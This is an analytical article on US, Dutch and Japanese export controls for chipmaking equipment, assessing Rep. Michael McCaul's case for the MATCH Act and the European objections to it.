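# Michael McCaul on matching Dutch and Japanese chipmaking-tool controls to US rules

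## Chipmaking tools and the differences between US, Dutch and Japanese rules

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, has served in the US House of Representatives since 2005 and chaired its Foreign Affairs Committee from January 2023 to January 2025 (The Hill, *Rep. Michael McCaul announces he will not seek reelection to House*). The committee has jurisdiction over export licensing for "dual-use" goods, which are civilian goods that also have military uses (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Jurisdiction*). Chipmaking machines are dual-use goods. McCaul did not run again in 2026 and leaves Congress when his term ends in January 2027 (FOX 26 Houston, *U.S. Rep. Michael McCaul will not seek re-election*).

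McCaul wants the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools to China as tightly as the United States does. He backs the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (H.R. 8170, or the MATCH Act), which would give allied governments 150 days to match US rules. If they did not, the United States would restrict their companies itself. In late November 2026, Congress was negotiating over whether to attach the act to its annual defence policy bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*.

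### The machines and their makers

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, repeating much the same steps for each layer. Deposition tools lay down a thin film, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Lithography tools shine light through a patterned plate to print the circuit on the wafer. Etching tools use plasma to carve the printed pattern into the material underneath. Inspection tools then measure the result and look for defects, since a fault in one layer can ruin the layers above it.

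The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography, and Nikon of Japan is a smaller supplier of lithography machines. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, is strong in etching, deposition, and the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive material and develops it after exposure, according to the market research firm TrendForce in *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research specialise in deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, specialises in inspection. The five companies other than Nikon hold 80–85% of the world market, Chris McGuire told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025). McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on US technology controls at the White House and the State Department and argues for tighter ones.

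AI chips need huge numbers of very small transistors, which a fab can print and etch only with advanced chipmaking tools. Tools account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to McGuire.

Most of the argument is about lithography machines, which differ in the type of light they use. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. An older family of machines uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most capable DUV machines are the immersion models, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail. China still buys immersion DUV machines, and its most advanced fabs rely on them.

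### How a control can work

A country-wide control restricts sales of a tool to every buyer in a country, while an entity-based control restricts sales only to named companies or factories. The main US entity-based control is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. The United States also uses end-use controls, which apply to any fab that makes chips above a set level of sophistication, whether or not it is listed.

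A country-wide control is easier to enforce because the seller does not need to know what happens inside the fab, but it also affects fabs that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Entity-based controls spare those fabs, but they allow a company to order a machine through an unlisted plant and then use it elsewhere in the group, a problem that TrendForce describes.

Each country's controls normally cover only its own exports, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML can ship a machine from Veldhoven to Shanghai. The exception is the US foreign direct product rule, which requires a US licence for certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology. The rule could apply widely, because ASML's and Tokyo Electron's advanced tools contain components that only US firms make. McGuire says a ban on every tool containing any US technology would have stopped practically all tool sales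 to China worldwide. The Biden administration chose narrower controls and tried to persuade the allies to join.

### The rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out which chips it wanted to stop Chinese companies from making. The think tank CSIS explains the thresholds in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*:

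- logic chips, which do the computing, at the 16-nanometre (nm) generation or better
- DRAM, or short-term memory, at 18 nm or better
- NAND, or long-term memory, with 128 layers or more.

BIS then divided the tools into two groups. It required a licence to sell anyone in China 11 types of equipment used only to make chips at those levels. It would presume denial for Chinese-owned companies, which amounts to a ban, and decide case by case for foreign-owned plants in China. Much other equipment is useful for both old and new chips, and BIS restricted it only at plants that make chips above the thresholds. For example, SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, could no longer buy US tools of either group for its 14 nm plants, but could still buy the general-purpose ones for its 28 nm plants.

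The US rules also covered components and expertise. BIS barred "US persons", including American citizens and companies, from servicing any equipment at an advanced Chinese fab, and US firms stopped on-site and remote maintenance there, according to McGuire.

Washington acted alone at first, which risked letting Dutch and Japanese firms backfill by making the sales that US firms no longer could. CSIS judged that China would need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. These figures are a judgement, not a calculation, and they assume that the foreign firms would spend billions developing rival products. Still, they explain why the administration wanted a deal quickly.

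Washington reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan in late January 2023. Durbin and Madhani (2023) reported it in *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*, citing one unnamed person, and the White House declined to comment. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since details remained open. CSIS's sources confirmed that it included limits on advanced lithography exports and a commitment to prevent backfilling. Without a published text, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Netherlands and Japan later did less than they had promised or had promised less than Washington wanted.

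Japan acted next, and since July 2023 it has required export licences for 23 categories of advanced chipmaking equipment, including lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools. TrendForce notes that the requirement formally covers all destinations and does not single out China.

A Dutch national licence requirement took effect on 1 September 2023, as the Government of the Netherlands (2023) announced in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. In lithography, it covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models. In September 2024 the government added a less precise class of immersion machine, which includes the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It expected this change to lead to nine licence applications initially and about five a year afterwards.

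For ASML, the 2024 change mostly meant applying to a different government for licences. A US regulation of October 2023 had covered those two models because of their American content, so until the change ASML needed US licences for the shipments that fell under US rules. That regulation does not apply where the exporting country controls the machine itself, so ASML now applies to the Dutch government, as ASML (2024) explained on the day of the announcement.

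The Dutch licence requirement applies to exports to any destination outside the EU. Officials judge each application separately, and the government stressed that the requirement "is not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, 2024, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*). A licence requirement can be as strict as a ban or much looser, depending on how many applications the government refuses, which the published rules do not determine.

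On 2 December 2024, BIS tightened US controls again. It added 24 types of chipmaking tool to the controls and 140 entries to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking tools, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

The Dutch widened their national control list again in January 2025 through an order in the government gazette, the Staatscourant (*Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2025). Later that year the EU added the most precise immersion machines to its common control list, so every member state must now require a licence for them. The less precise class stayed on the Dutch list. The current annex appears in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). Besides whole lithography machines, it covers certain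 deposition, cleaning and inspection tools, specially designed parts and software, and equipment that raises the output of a listed lithography machine by 1% or more.

The present rules compare as follows.

| | What the rules restrict | For whom | Servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Listed advanced tools and their specially designed components; at advanced fabs, all US tools | Listed tools: all of China, with near-certain refusal for Chinese-owned firms. Other tools: advanced fabs and firms on the Entity List | Covered: US persons may not service any equipment at advanced Chinese fabs |
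| **Netherlands** | No EUV exports to China; licences for listed immersion DUV, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools | Buyers outside the EU, case by case | Largely not covered, though specially designed parts and software for listed tools can need a licence |
| **Japan** | Licences for 23 categories of advanced tool | Buyers in all foreign countries | Largely not covered |

US rules differ most from those of the Netherlands and Japan on sales to advanced fabs and to Chinese toolmakers. The country-wide controls are closer, and McGuire, who wants the allies to do more, describes theirs as "aligned" with the American ones. TrendForce says the equipment lists are not identical, so "aligned" is best taken to mean that they cover broadly the same machines. At advanced fabs, the United States blocks every American tool, however old, while the allies block only certain advanced tools and largely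 do not restrict servicing. The allies also have not restricted sales of components to Chinese toolmakers, except components specially designed for tools they already control country-wide.

### Two ASML machines at an advanced fab

Suppose SMIC South, the site of China's largest 7 nm production line, wants to buy an immersion machine from ASML. Under the Dutch *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published in the Staatscourant, a machine falls in the less precise class if its light has a wavelength of 193 nm or more, it can print features of 45 nm or smaller, and its "dedicated chuck overlay" is above 1.50 nm and no more than 2.40 nm.

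Feature size comes from a formula:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. A typical immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nm, inside the 45 nm limit. A dry DUV machine, which has no water film, has an aperture of about 0.93, which gives about 52 nm, outside the limit. The limit therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones.

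Overlay measures how far out of line a machine prints a new pattern on one it has already printed, so a smaller number is better. It matters a great deal in China, where fabs lack EUV and have to print their finest layers in several passes. If the passes do not line up, the circuit fails.

The NXT:1980i's overlay falls within the 1.50–2.40 nm band, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to send one to SMIC South, and the government may refuse. The NXT:1965i is an older immersion model with an overlay above the 2.40 nm ceiling, so the Dutch order requires no licence for it, even when the buyer is an advanced fab. The US rules do not cover it either, because the matching US entry also has an upper limit and the Netherlands is exempt from the December 2024 foreign direct product rule.

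Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called this a loophole in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio in April 2026. He cited reports that ASML planned to start shipping the machines to China by the end of the year. He wanted the Dutch to treat the NXT:1965i "no more permissively" than the NXT:1980i at any Chinese fab, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026). He complained that governments had drawn the limits around the machines then on the market, and that ASML was now reviving a discontinued model that fell just outside them. If the Dutch would not act, he wanted BIS to remove the upper limit from its own entry and, if necessary, use the foreign direct product rule.

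"Loophole" is a fair word for the effect, but it puts too much of the blame on the Dutch. Any numerical limit leaves some machine just outside it, and that machine is less useful because it is less precise. Moolenaar's better evidence is ASML's own marketing, which presents the NXT:1965i as a tool for volume production below 20 nm, close to the level that the controls are meant to prevent. But the US control list has the same gap. The US also bars all US tools from advanced fabs, so if ASML were an American company, it could not sell the machine to SMIC South at all.

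The Dutch do not appear to have closed the gap since. The annex in force from 15 November 2025 keeps the ceiling at 2.40 nm. On 26 November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the MATCH Act went "far, far too far". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported that his cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass, but mentioned no new Dutch restriction.

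## McCaul's case and the facts it rests on

### McCaul's statements before 2026

McCaul has called for tighter chip controls for years, but in 2023 and 2024 he publicly criticized Washington, not the allies. In 2023, before American chip executives came to the capital to lobby for weaker controls, he said he supported the October 2022 rules on advanced chips and wanted the administration to update them. That short statement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls*, did not mention chipmaking tools or allies.

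Late that year he wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, together with Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the House Select Committee on China. In the letter, which appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures*, they asked for BIS to close workarounds that let advanced chips and tools reach China. They complained that BIS had lifted controls on some tools, including lithography machines, in 2015. They also asked for full sanctions on SMIC and on Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips. All of this concerned US rules and how BIS enforced them, and they asked for nothing from the Netherlands or Japan.

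At a hearing in March 2024, McCaul asked Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, why controls on a whole sector work better than sanctions on one company, which can change its name overnight. Estevez answered that the sector-based approach was "way more effective", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Hearing on Countering China* (2024). The same reasoning supports country-wide controls on tools. But McCaul was discussing American technology in Chinese weapons and surveillance systems that day, and he did not raise allied toolmakers.

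His most detailed complaint, again only about US licensing and enforcement, came in a letter to Estevez on 4 November 2024. SMIC had made a 7 nm chip for a Huawei phone, and McCaul (2024) took this as evidence that SMIC was breaking US export law. He wrote that BIS presumed denial only for SMIC South, so it could refuse a tool for that plant but approve it for a neighbouring one, even though a "wafer bridge" for moving wafers connected the two. He cited data his committee had released in 2021 showing that in about six months BIS had approved $40 billion of exports to SMIC and denied fewer than 1% of licences. He wanted BIS to inspect every SMIC plant and, if China refused a full audit, to pause the company's licences.

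McCaul's public explanation for SMIC's progress changed, though he may have said more to allied diplomats in private. In 2024 he thought BIS had probably approved enough licences for SMIC to stockpile what it needed. By 2026 he was blaming sales by allied companies. Both explanations can be partly true, but the more American equipment SMIC received under licence, the less its progress depended on allied firms replacing American ones.

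### The April 2026 speech

McCaul spoke for the MATCH Act on 23 April 2026, when the Foreign Affairs Committee met to consider it. The Office of Rep. Michael McCaul's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026) has the full text. His argument runs as follows:

1. In his first term, President Trump obtained a signed, "ironclad" agreement from the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep the most advanced lithography machines of ASML and Tokyo Electron out of China.
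2. Biden widened the controls but "naively acted on trust" instead of getting a strict agreement.
3. American firms gave up sales in China because they believed that the allies would follow.
4. The allies did not follow. Their firms are now backfilling with "the exact same tools American companies are banned from selling", often built with American software and components.
5. China is therefore leaping ahead with technology that it cannot build itself.

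He concluded that the United States needs signed commitments from its allies, and that the act's deadline would produce them.

### How the Dutch came to block EUV

The Dutch decision on EUV is well documented, mainly in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020), a Reuters investigation based largely on unnamed officials. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules at the time applied to a foreign-made product if US components made up more than 25% of its value, so the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that it fell short.

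American officials were left to persuade the Dutch. They held at least four rounds of talks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. Soon after the visit, the Dutch decided not to renew it, and the $150 million machine stayed in Europe.

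Six months later ASML was still waiting for an answer to a new application. In January 2020 the US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, confirmed the American lobbying, saying "We have made it very clear to the Dutch", but he did not describe a completed agreement (DutchNews.nl, *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China*, 2020).

Alper and colleagues do not mention a signed agreement or any Japanese involvement. The Dutch foreign ministry told them that it had sovereign discretion over such licences, which would be an unusual thing to say if it had made a binding commitment. An agreement could still be confidential, or date from later in 2020. McCaul says that he was "a part of" it and discussed it with the ambassadors, so he may know of an unpublished document. But the public evidence shows only a Dutch licensing decision made under American pressure.

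The decision has lasted, which matters more than its form. Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that in June 2026, after a press report that US officials feared an EUV machine had reached China, ASML said it had never shipped one there. McCaul is right that the first Trump administration began this policy and that it worked.

The Japanese half of his claim is weaker, because Tokyo Electron does not make lithography machines. Envalith's company profile, *Tokyo Electron Limited*, lists none among the company's products. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, names Canon and Nikon as ASML's competitors in lithography. McCaul may have meant Tokyo Electron's coating and developing machines, which fabs use alongside lithography tools. Even if he did, Japan introduced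 its licence requirement for advanced tools in July 2023, when Biden was president.

"Trust" also describes Biden's approach poorly. Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) quotes Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, as saying in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard". After the January 2023 understanding, the Netherlands and Japan introduced legally binding licence requirements for many more machines than the EUV decision covered.

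Biden did fail to get the allies to stop all tool sales to advanced Chinese fabs. There is no sign that Trump's first administration managed it either, and its policy on SMIC was loose. When it put the company on the Entity List in December 2020, it presumed denial only for license applications covering items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. McCaul objected at the time, as he reminded Estevez in 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that, under that policy, BIS approved 110 of the 196 applications that one unnamed toolmaker filed between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates, and denied 22.

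### Sales to China by company

The House Select Committee on the CCP's main evidence that American firms bear an unfair burden was sales data it obtained from the five leading toolmakers. Together, the five companies sold $38 billion of tools and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. These sales made up 39% of their worldwide revenue.

The table combines the committee's data, including shares reported in Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025), with later company results. The ASML row draws on Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. For 2025, Tokyo Electron's share comes from AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, and Applied Materials' figures come from MarketBeat (2025) and Applied Materials (2025). Most amounts are approximate because they are calculated from published shares and totals. The companies' financial years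 also do not match exactly.

| China sales, with share of company revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ASML** (machines only, without servicing) | – | €8.9bn (41%) | €8.1bn (33%) |
| **Tokyo Electron** | – | $5.8bn (44%) | 34% in January–March |
| **Applied Materials** | – | $9.8bn (36%) | $7.9bn (28%) |
| **Lam Research** | $4.4bn (26%) | $6.3bn (42%) | – |
| **KLA** (what remains of the five-company total) | – | $4–5bn | – |

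ASML's 2024 revenue from China, including servicing, was about $11.6 billion. Subtracting that and Tokyo Electron's $5.8 billion from the total leaves roughly $20 billion for the three American companies, more than ASML and Tokyo Electron combined.

In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen found that the three American firms' China revenue also grew, and that it grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML and the leading Japanese firms also did better in China than elsewhere. Allen thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese fabs stockpiled tools because they expected tighter controls. Some toolmakers told the China committee that customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, so they shipped China its backlog of orders from 2021 and 2022. Either way, a jump in allied sales does not by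 itself show that allied firms replaced American ones.

Allen also found that American firms increasingly supplied China from factories abroad. Their tool sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of US tool exports to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told him that much of this shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. The companies did comply, as McCaul says, but some did so by moving production abroad, which reduced the sales they had to give up.

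The boom had already peaked by the time McCaul described foreign companies as "rushing in". ASML's machine sales to China fell in 2025, and the company expected China to provide only about 20% of its total sales in 2026, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. Tokyo Electron's overseas revenue fell 1.7% in the year to March 2026, which Envalith attributes mainly to weaker Chinese investment.

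### Which allied sales replaced American ones

A sale to China is backfilling only if a US firm makes a competing tool that US rules bar it from selling to the same buyer. The closest available measure is the China committee's count of sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List, the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were restricted at the time of sale, compared with $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron and $2.98 billion for ASML.

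The sales trend also supports McCaul's case. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that between 2022 and 2024 the American firms' sales to these buyers fell by 56%, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. The American decline is less certain, because a footnote in the same report describes those sales as roughly steady under one definition, and Applied Materials supplied its data on a different basis from the others.

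A better comparison is of sales before and after the US listing, across all the companies restricted by February 2025. In 2024 these companies provided about the same share of worldwide revenue for Lam and KLA (20%) as for ASML and Tokyo Electron (19%). But companies that were already restricted at the time provided only 2% of revenue for the American pair, against 9% for the allied pair. American firms mostly stopped selling to a company once Washington listed it, while allied firms continued, so McCaul is right on this point that the allies did not follow.

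However, some of the tripling must come from existing customers being reclassified as restricted, rather than from allied suppliers backfilling for American ones, though the figures do not show how much. After the United States listed Yangtze Memory, China's largest maker of NAND chips, in December 2022, any allied sale to it counted as a sale to a restricted company, even if the supplier had sold it the same tools for years.

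Most of the money also went to ASML, and the committee accepts that American firms do not compete with it in lithography. After the Dutch stopped exports of ASML's best immersion models to China, Chinese buyers nearly tripled their orders for the less precise NXT:1980i between 2023 and 2024. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. No American company lost those orders, because none makes such a machine. The sales may well have damaged US security, but they were lawful exports of a tool that governments had chosen not to control country-wide.

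Tokyo Electron is the best test of backfilling because it competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam in etching and deposition. Its $1.23 billion of sales to restricted companies was about 3% of what China paid the five toolmakers in 2024. That share is a rough guide to the scale of backfilling. It could be too high because it includes sales that Tokyo Electron would have made anyway, or too low because it leaves out smaller Japanese suppliers and may miss advanced fabs that US end-use rules covered before the companies running them were listed. The committee did not allege that any of the five toolmakers broke the law.

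Dean Ball made the backfilling argument to Congress in November 2025. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He testified that US rules "largely" forbid American firms to export etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools to Chinese companies, while Tokyo Electron may sell tools that work the same way. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) called the result "the worst of both worlds", because American firms lose money and China gets the technology anyway. This is a fair account of sales to a listed company or an advanced fab. It is too broad for China as a whole, since American firms could not have earned some $20 billion there in 2024 if the rules had largely shut them out. Ball gave no sales figures showing how much business had moved.

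Lam's record points to another gap, unrelated to allies. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies that were already restricted fell by $900 million, while its sales to all the companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that Lam moved business from listed companies to others that had taken over their role but were not yet listed. Tokyo Electron sold less than Lam to the same wider group in 2024, about $3 billion. Chinese companies could get round the US lists by buying American tools through a new firm, without a Japanese supplier.

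American toolmakers have still lost business in China. Applied Materials' chief executive said that rule changes had shrunk the market open to it there, and the company expected wider US restrictions to cost it $600 million in its 2026 financial year, according to Parameter's *Applied Materials (AMAT) Stock Slides on China Demand Warning*. That is about 2% of its 2025 revenue. Some of the lost business goes to Chinese rivals rather than allied ones, and matching allied controls would not win it back. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, which is more critical of the controls than Allen's paper, argues that unilateral US rules have pushed Chinese fabs to design American tools out of their production lines.

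### Tools that China cannot build

McCaul's last claim, that China is advancing with tools it cannot build, is strongest for lithography. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that, as of October 2025, China had not produced a commercially viable DUV or EUV machine. Reuters reported two months later that Chinese scientists had built an EUV prototype, but a prototype is far from a machine that can run continuously in a fab. Ball told Congress that every AI chip Huawei makes depends on ASML's immersion machines, as does the high-bandwidth memory such chips need.

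The phrase "leaps ahead" is harder to defend. The China committee cited a US government estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, although one outside analysis put the figure at 800,000. The committee expected American companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million in the United States that year. It also credited existing US, Dutch and Japanese controls with helping to hold back China's advanced production.

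China is much closer to replacing foreign suppliers in cleaning, etching and deposition, where Caixin Global reports that Chinese toolmakers have made breakthroughs. Tokyo Electron could take sales from Applied Materials and Lam in these same markets. McCaul's commercial complaint is therefore best supported for tools that China is learning to make, while his security argument rests mainly on a Dutch machine that has no American competitor.

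## Should allied controls be agreed or imposed?

McCaul wants to seek an agreement first and impose controls only if talks fail. In a speech published by his office, he called for a 150-day deadline to negotiate an "ironclad signed agreement" that the allies would match US controls. If they refused, the United States would put export controls on the American intellectual property inside their tools, so that neither American nor allied firms could sell such tools to China.

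The European Commission is also willing to coordinate more closely with Washington. But it and the Dutch government reject the second step, in which Washington would decide what a Dutch company may sell from a Dutch factory.

### How the MATCH Act would work

There are three public versions of the act. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the first on 2 April 2026, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, followed on 13 April with the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, co-sponsored. Baumgartner then offered the Foreign Affairs Committee a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R.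 8170* (2026). All three follow the same steps:

1. The Commerce Department, acting through the head of BIS, and the State Department list the tools and fabs that need controls.
2. US diplomats start asking allied governments to control them as soon as the act becomes law.
3. At the deadline, officials tell Congress which allies have matching controls in force.
4. The Commerce Department imposes US controls on tools from the allies that do not.
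5. Officials may lift those controls once an ally complies, but must bring them back if it later weakens its rules.

The versions differ on timing and on how readily the US controls would follow.

| | House bill | House substitute | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **List of tools and fabs due** | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| **Deadline for allies** | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| **Possible extension** | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
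| **Licence policy for sales** | Denial | Presumption of denial | Denial |
| **When US controls follow** | Unless every ally has matched | Unless every ally has matched | When officials certify that an ally has not matched, diplomacy has failed and delay would harm security |
| **Expiry** | Five years | Five years | None |

The Senate bill gives an administration more discretion not to impose controls, because officials must make a finding against each country before any apply to it. It also calls a diplomatic agreement the "best and most sustainable path to alignment" and mentions positive incentives. But none of the versions provides any incentives, and officials would only assess which ones might help.

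### What the allies would have to match

Officials would list a tool if China does not make a comparable one in high volume. Under the Senate bill, China would count as doing so only if its production met 75% of demand from China and the other countries of concern, and if advanced chipmakers elsewhere found the Chinese tool at least as good a choice as the market leader's.

Congress would set part of the list itself. The original House bill names all immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay", so it would cover the NXT:1965i, which current Dutch and US rules do not. The substitute replaces those words with references to the US control list and removes one technical condition from the lithography entry, probably with the same effect. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that a revised draft of 16 April kept the immersion restrictions in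 full.

That draft dropped a country-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve chips at very low temperatures, a market that Lam and Tokyo Electron dominate. The main new country-wide ban would therefore fall on immersion machines, which ASML and Nikon make but no American company does.

McCaul said that under the bill the allies would match "the controls we already have in place on our equipment". That is fair for sales to advanced fabs, where American firms already face a near-total ban, but not for immersion machines, because the United States does not currently restrict all of them country-wide either. The Netherlands would be accepting a new control that costs ASML a great deal and American toolmakers very little.

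Controls on fabs would also become broader. The original House bill covers advanced fabs in China and every plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Chinese toolmakers and several other companies, and to their affiliates and joint-venture partners. That would address McCaul's 2024 complaint that BIS could refuse a tool for one SMIC plant and approve it for the plant next door. The substitute is narrower and no longer names Huawei, but it would still cover any advanced fab that Huawei runs in China. All versions exempt existing fabs in China that remain under non-Chinese ownership.

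An ally could meet the test with country-wide controls or with "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". It would have to refuse nearly all the sales that Washington would refuse, but it would not have to copy the American regulations. The current Dutch system of judging each application separately would pass only if the government refused almost every application. The allies would also need rules for selling older tools to listed fabs and for servicing tools there.

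The texts all require controls to be in force by the deadline. None requires the signed agreement McCaul speaks of, so a government could meet the requirement by changing its rules without signing anything. If it had signed a promise but not yet changed its rules, it would fail, though it might qualify for an extension.

The difference matters because changing export rules takes time. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took about six months to bring in its licence requirement and the Netherlands took about seven. Those months came after the main negotiation, whereas the 150 days would have to cover both the negotiation and the new rules. The substitute's 240 days, or 150 days with the full extension, would be more realistic.

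### Why US rules do not already reach ASML and Tokyo Electron

US law gives BIS two main ways to control a tool made abroad, one of which depends on how much American content the tool contains. ASML's EUV machine had too little to be covered this way, and the stricter content rule for some immersion machines does not apply when Dutch controls cover them.

BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan from the foreign direct product rule in December 2024. Without the exemption, many of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to China would need an American licence.

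BIS chose to write the exemption into its own regulations and could remove it without waiting for Congress. The House substitute lists "removing existing license exemptions" among the methods the Commerce Department could use against an ally that missed the deadline. The act's main legal effect would be to require the administration to use a power that is now optional. Tom's Hardware likewise considers this transfer of authority to Congress the biggest change in the bill.

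The department could also forbid American suppliers to provide a part for any machine bound for China, even if the machine itself stayed outside US jurisdiction. The substitute lists deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers as parts to consider. ASML's Cymer subsidiary makes such light sources in San Diego, so a ban could keep a Dutch machine from reaching China without any action by the Dutch government.

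The MATCH Act would require BIS, after imposing controls, to write to the heads of allied toolmakers setting out their obligations and the penalties. These would be "is informed" letters, which McCaul attacked at the same committee meeting. His bill, the BIS License Administration Enhancement Act, would turn such letters into public rules, because he thinks private notices let a company's competitors operate under different terms. The MATCH Act's letters, however, would accompany published regulations.

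### The Dutch and European case

The Dutch government mainly objects to the US deciding its export rules. Its foreign ministry holds that each country should set its own and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament "We will not simply be told what to do", as Stan reported. He intends to ask the US administration not to enforce the act if it passes.

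Prime Minister Rob Jetten also objected to the bill's substance. He called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*. The charge of disproportion has some merit, since a country-wide ban on immersion machines would also hit fabs that make only ordinary chips. The American reply is that narrower controls are too easy to evade. Which point matters more depends on how many machines Chinese companies divert.

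At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, and several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on Politico, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying afterwards: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He said that European controls worked, that there was "no leakage", and that the EU would coordinate more closely with Washington "on an equal footing".

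Šefčovič's point about leakage does not answer McCaul. Leakage normally means goods reaching China in breach of the rules, whereas McCaul objects mainly to sales that the rules allow. European controls, as governments had written them, allowed ASML's $2.98 billion of sales to restricted companies in 2024. Šefčovič can fairly say that Europe enforces its rules, but that leaves open whether the rules are strict enough.

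Germany also has companies to protect. Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, warned that the measures would burden European high-tech companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supply chains, Xinhua reported. The laser maker Trumpf is another important German supplier. The bills count components as covered equipment and define an "allied supplier country" as any friendly country that makes such equipment. Germany could therefore face the same deadline as the Netherlands and Japan, even though it makes parts for lithography machines rather than the machines themselves.

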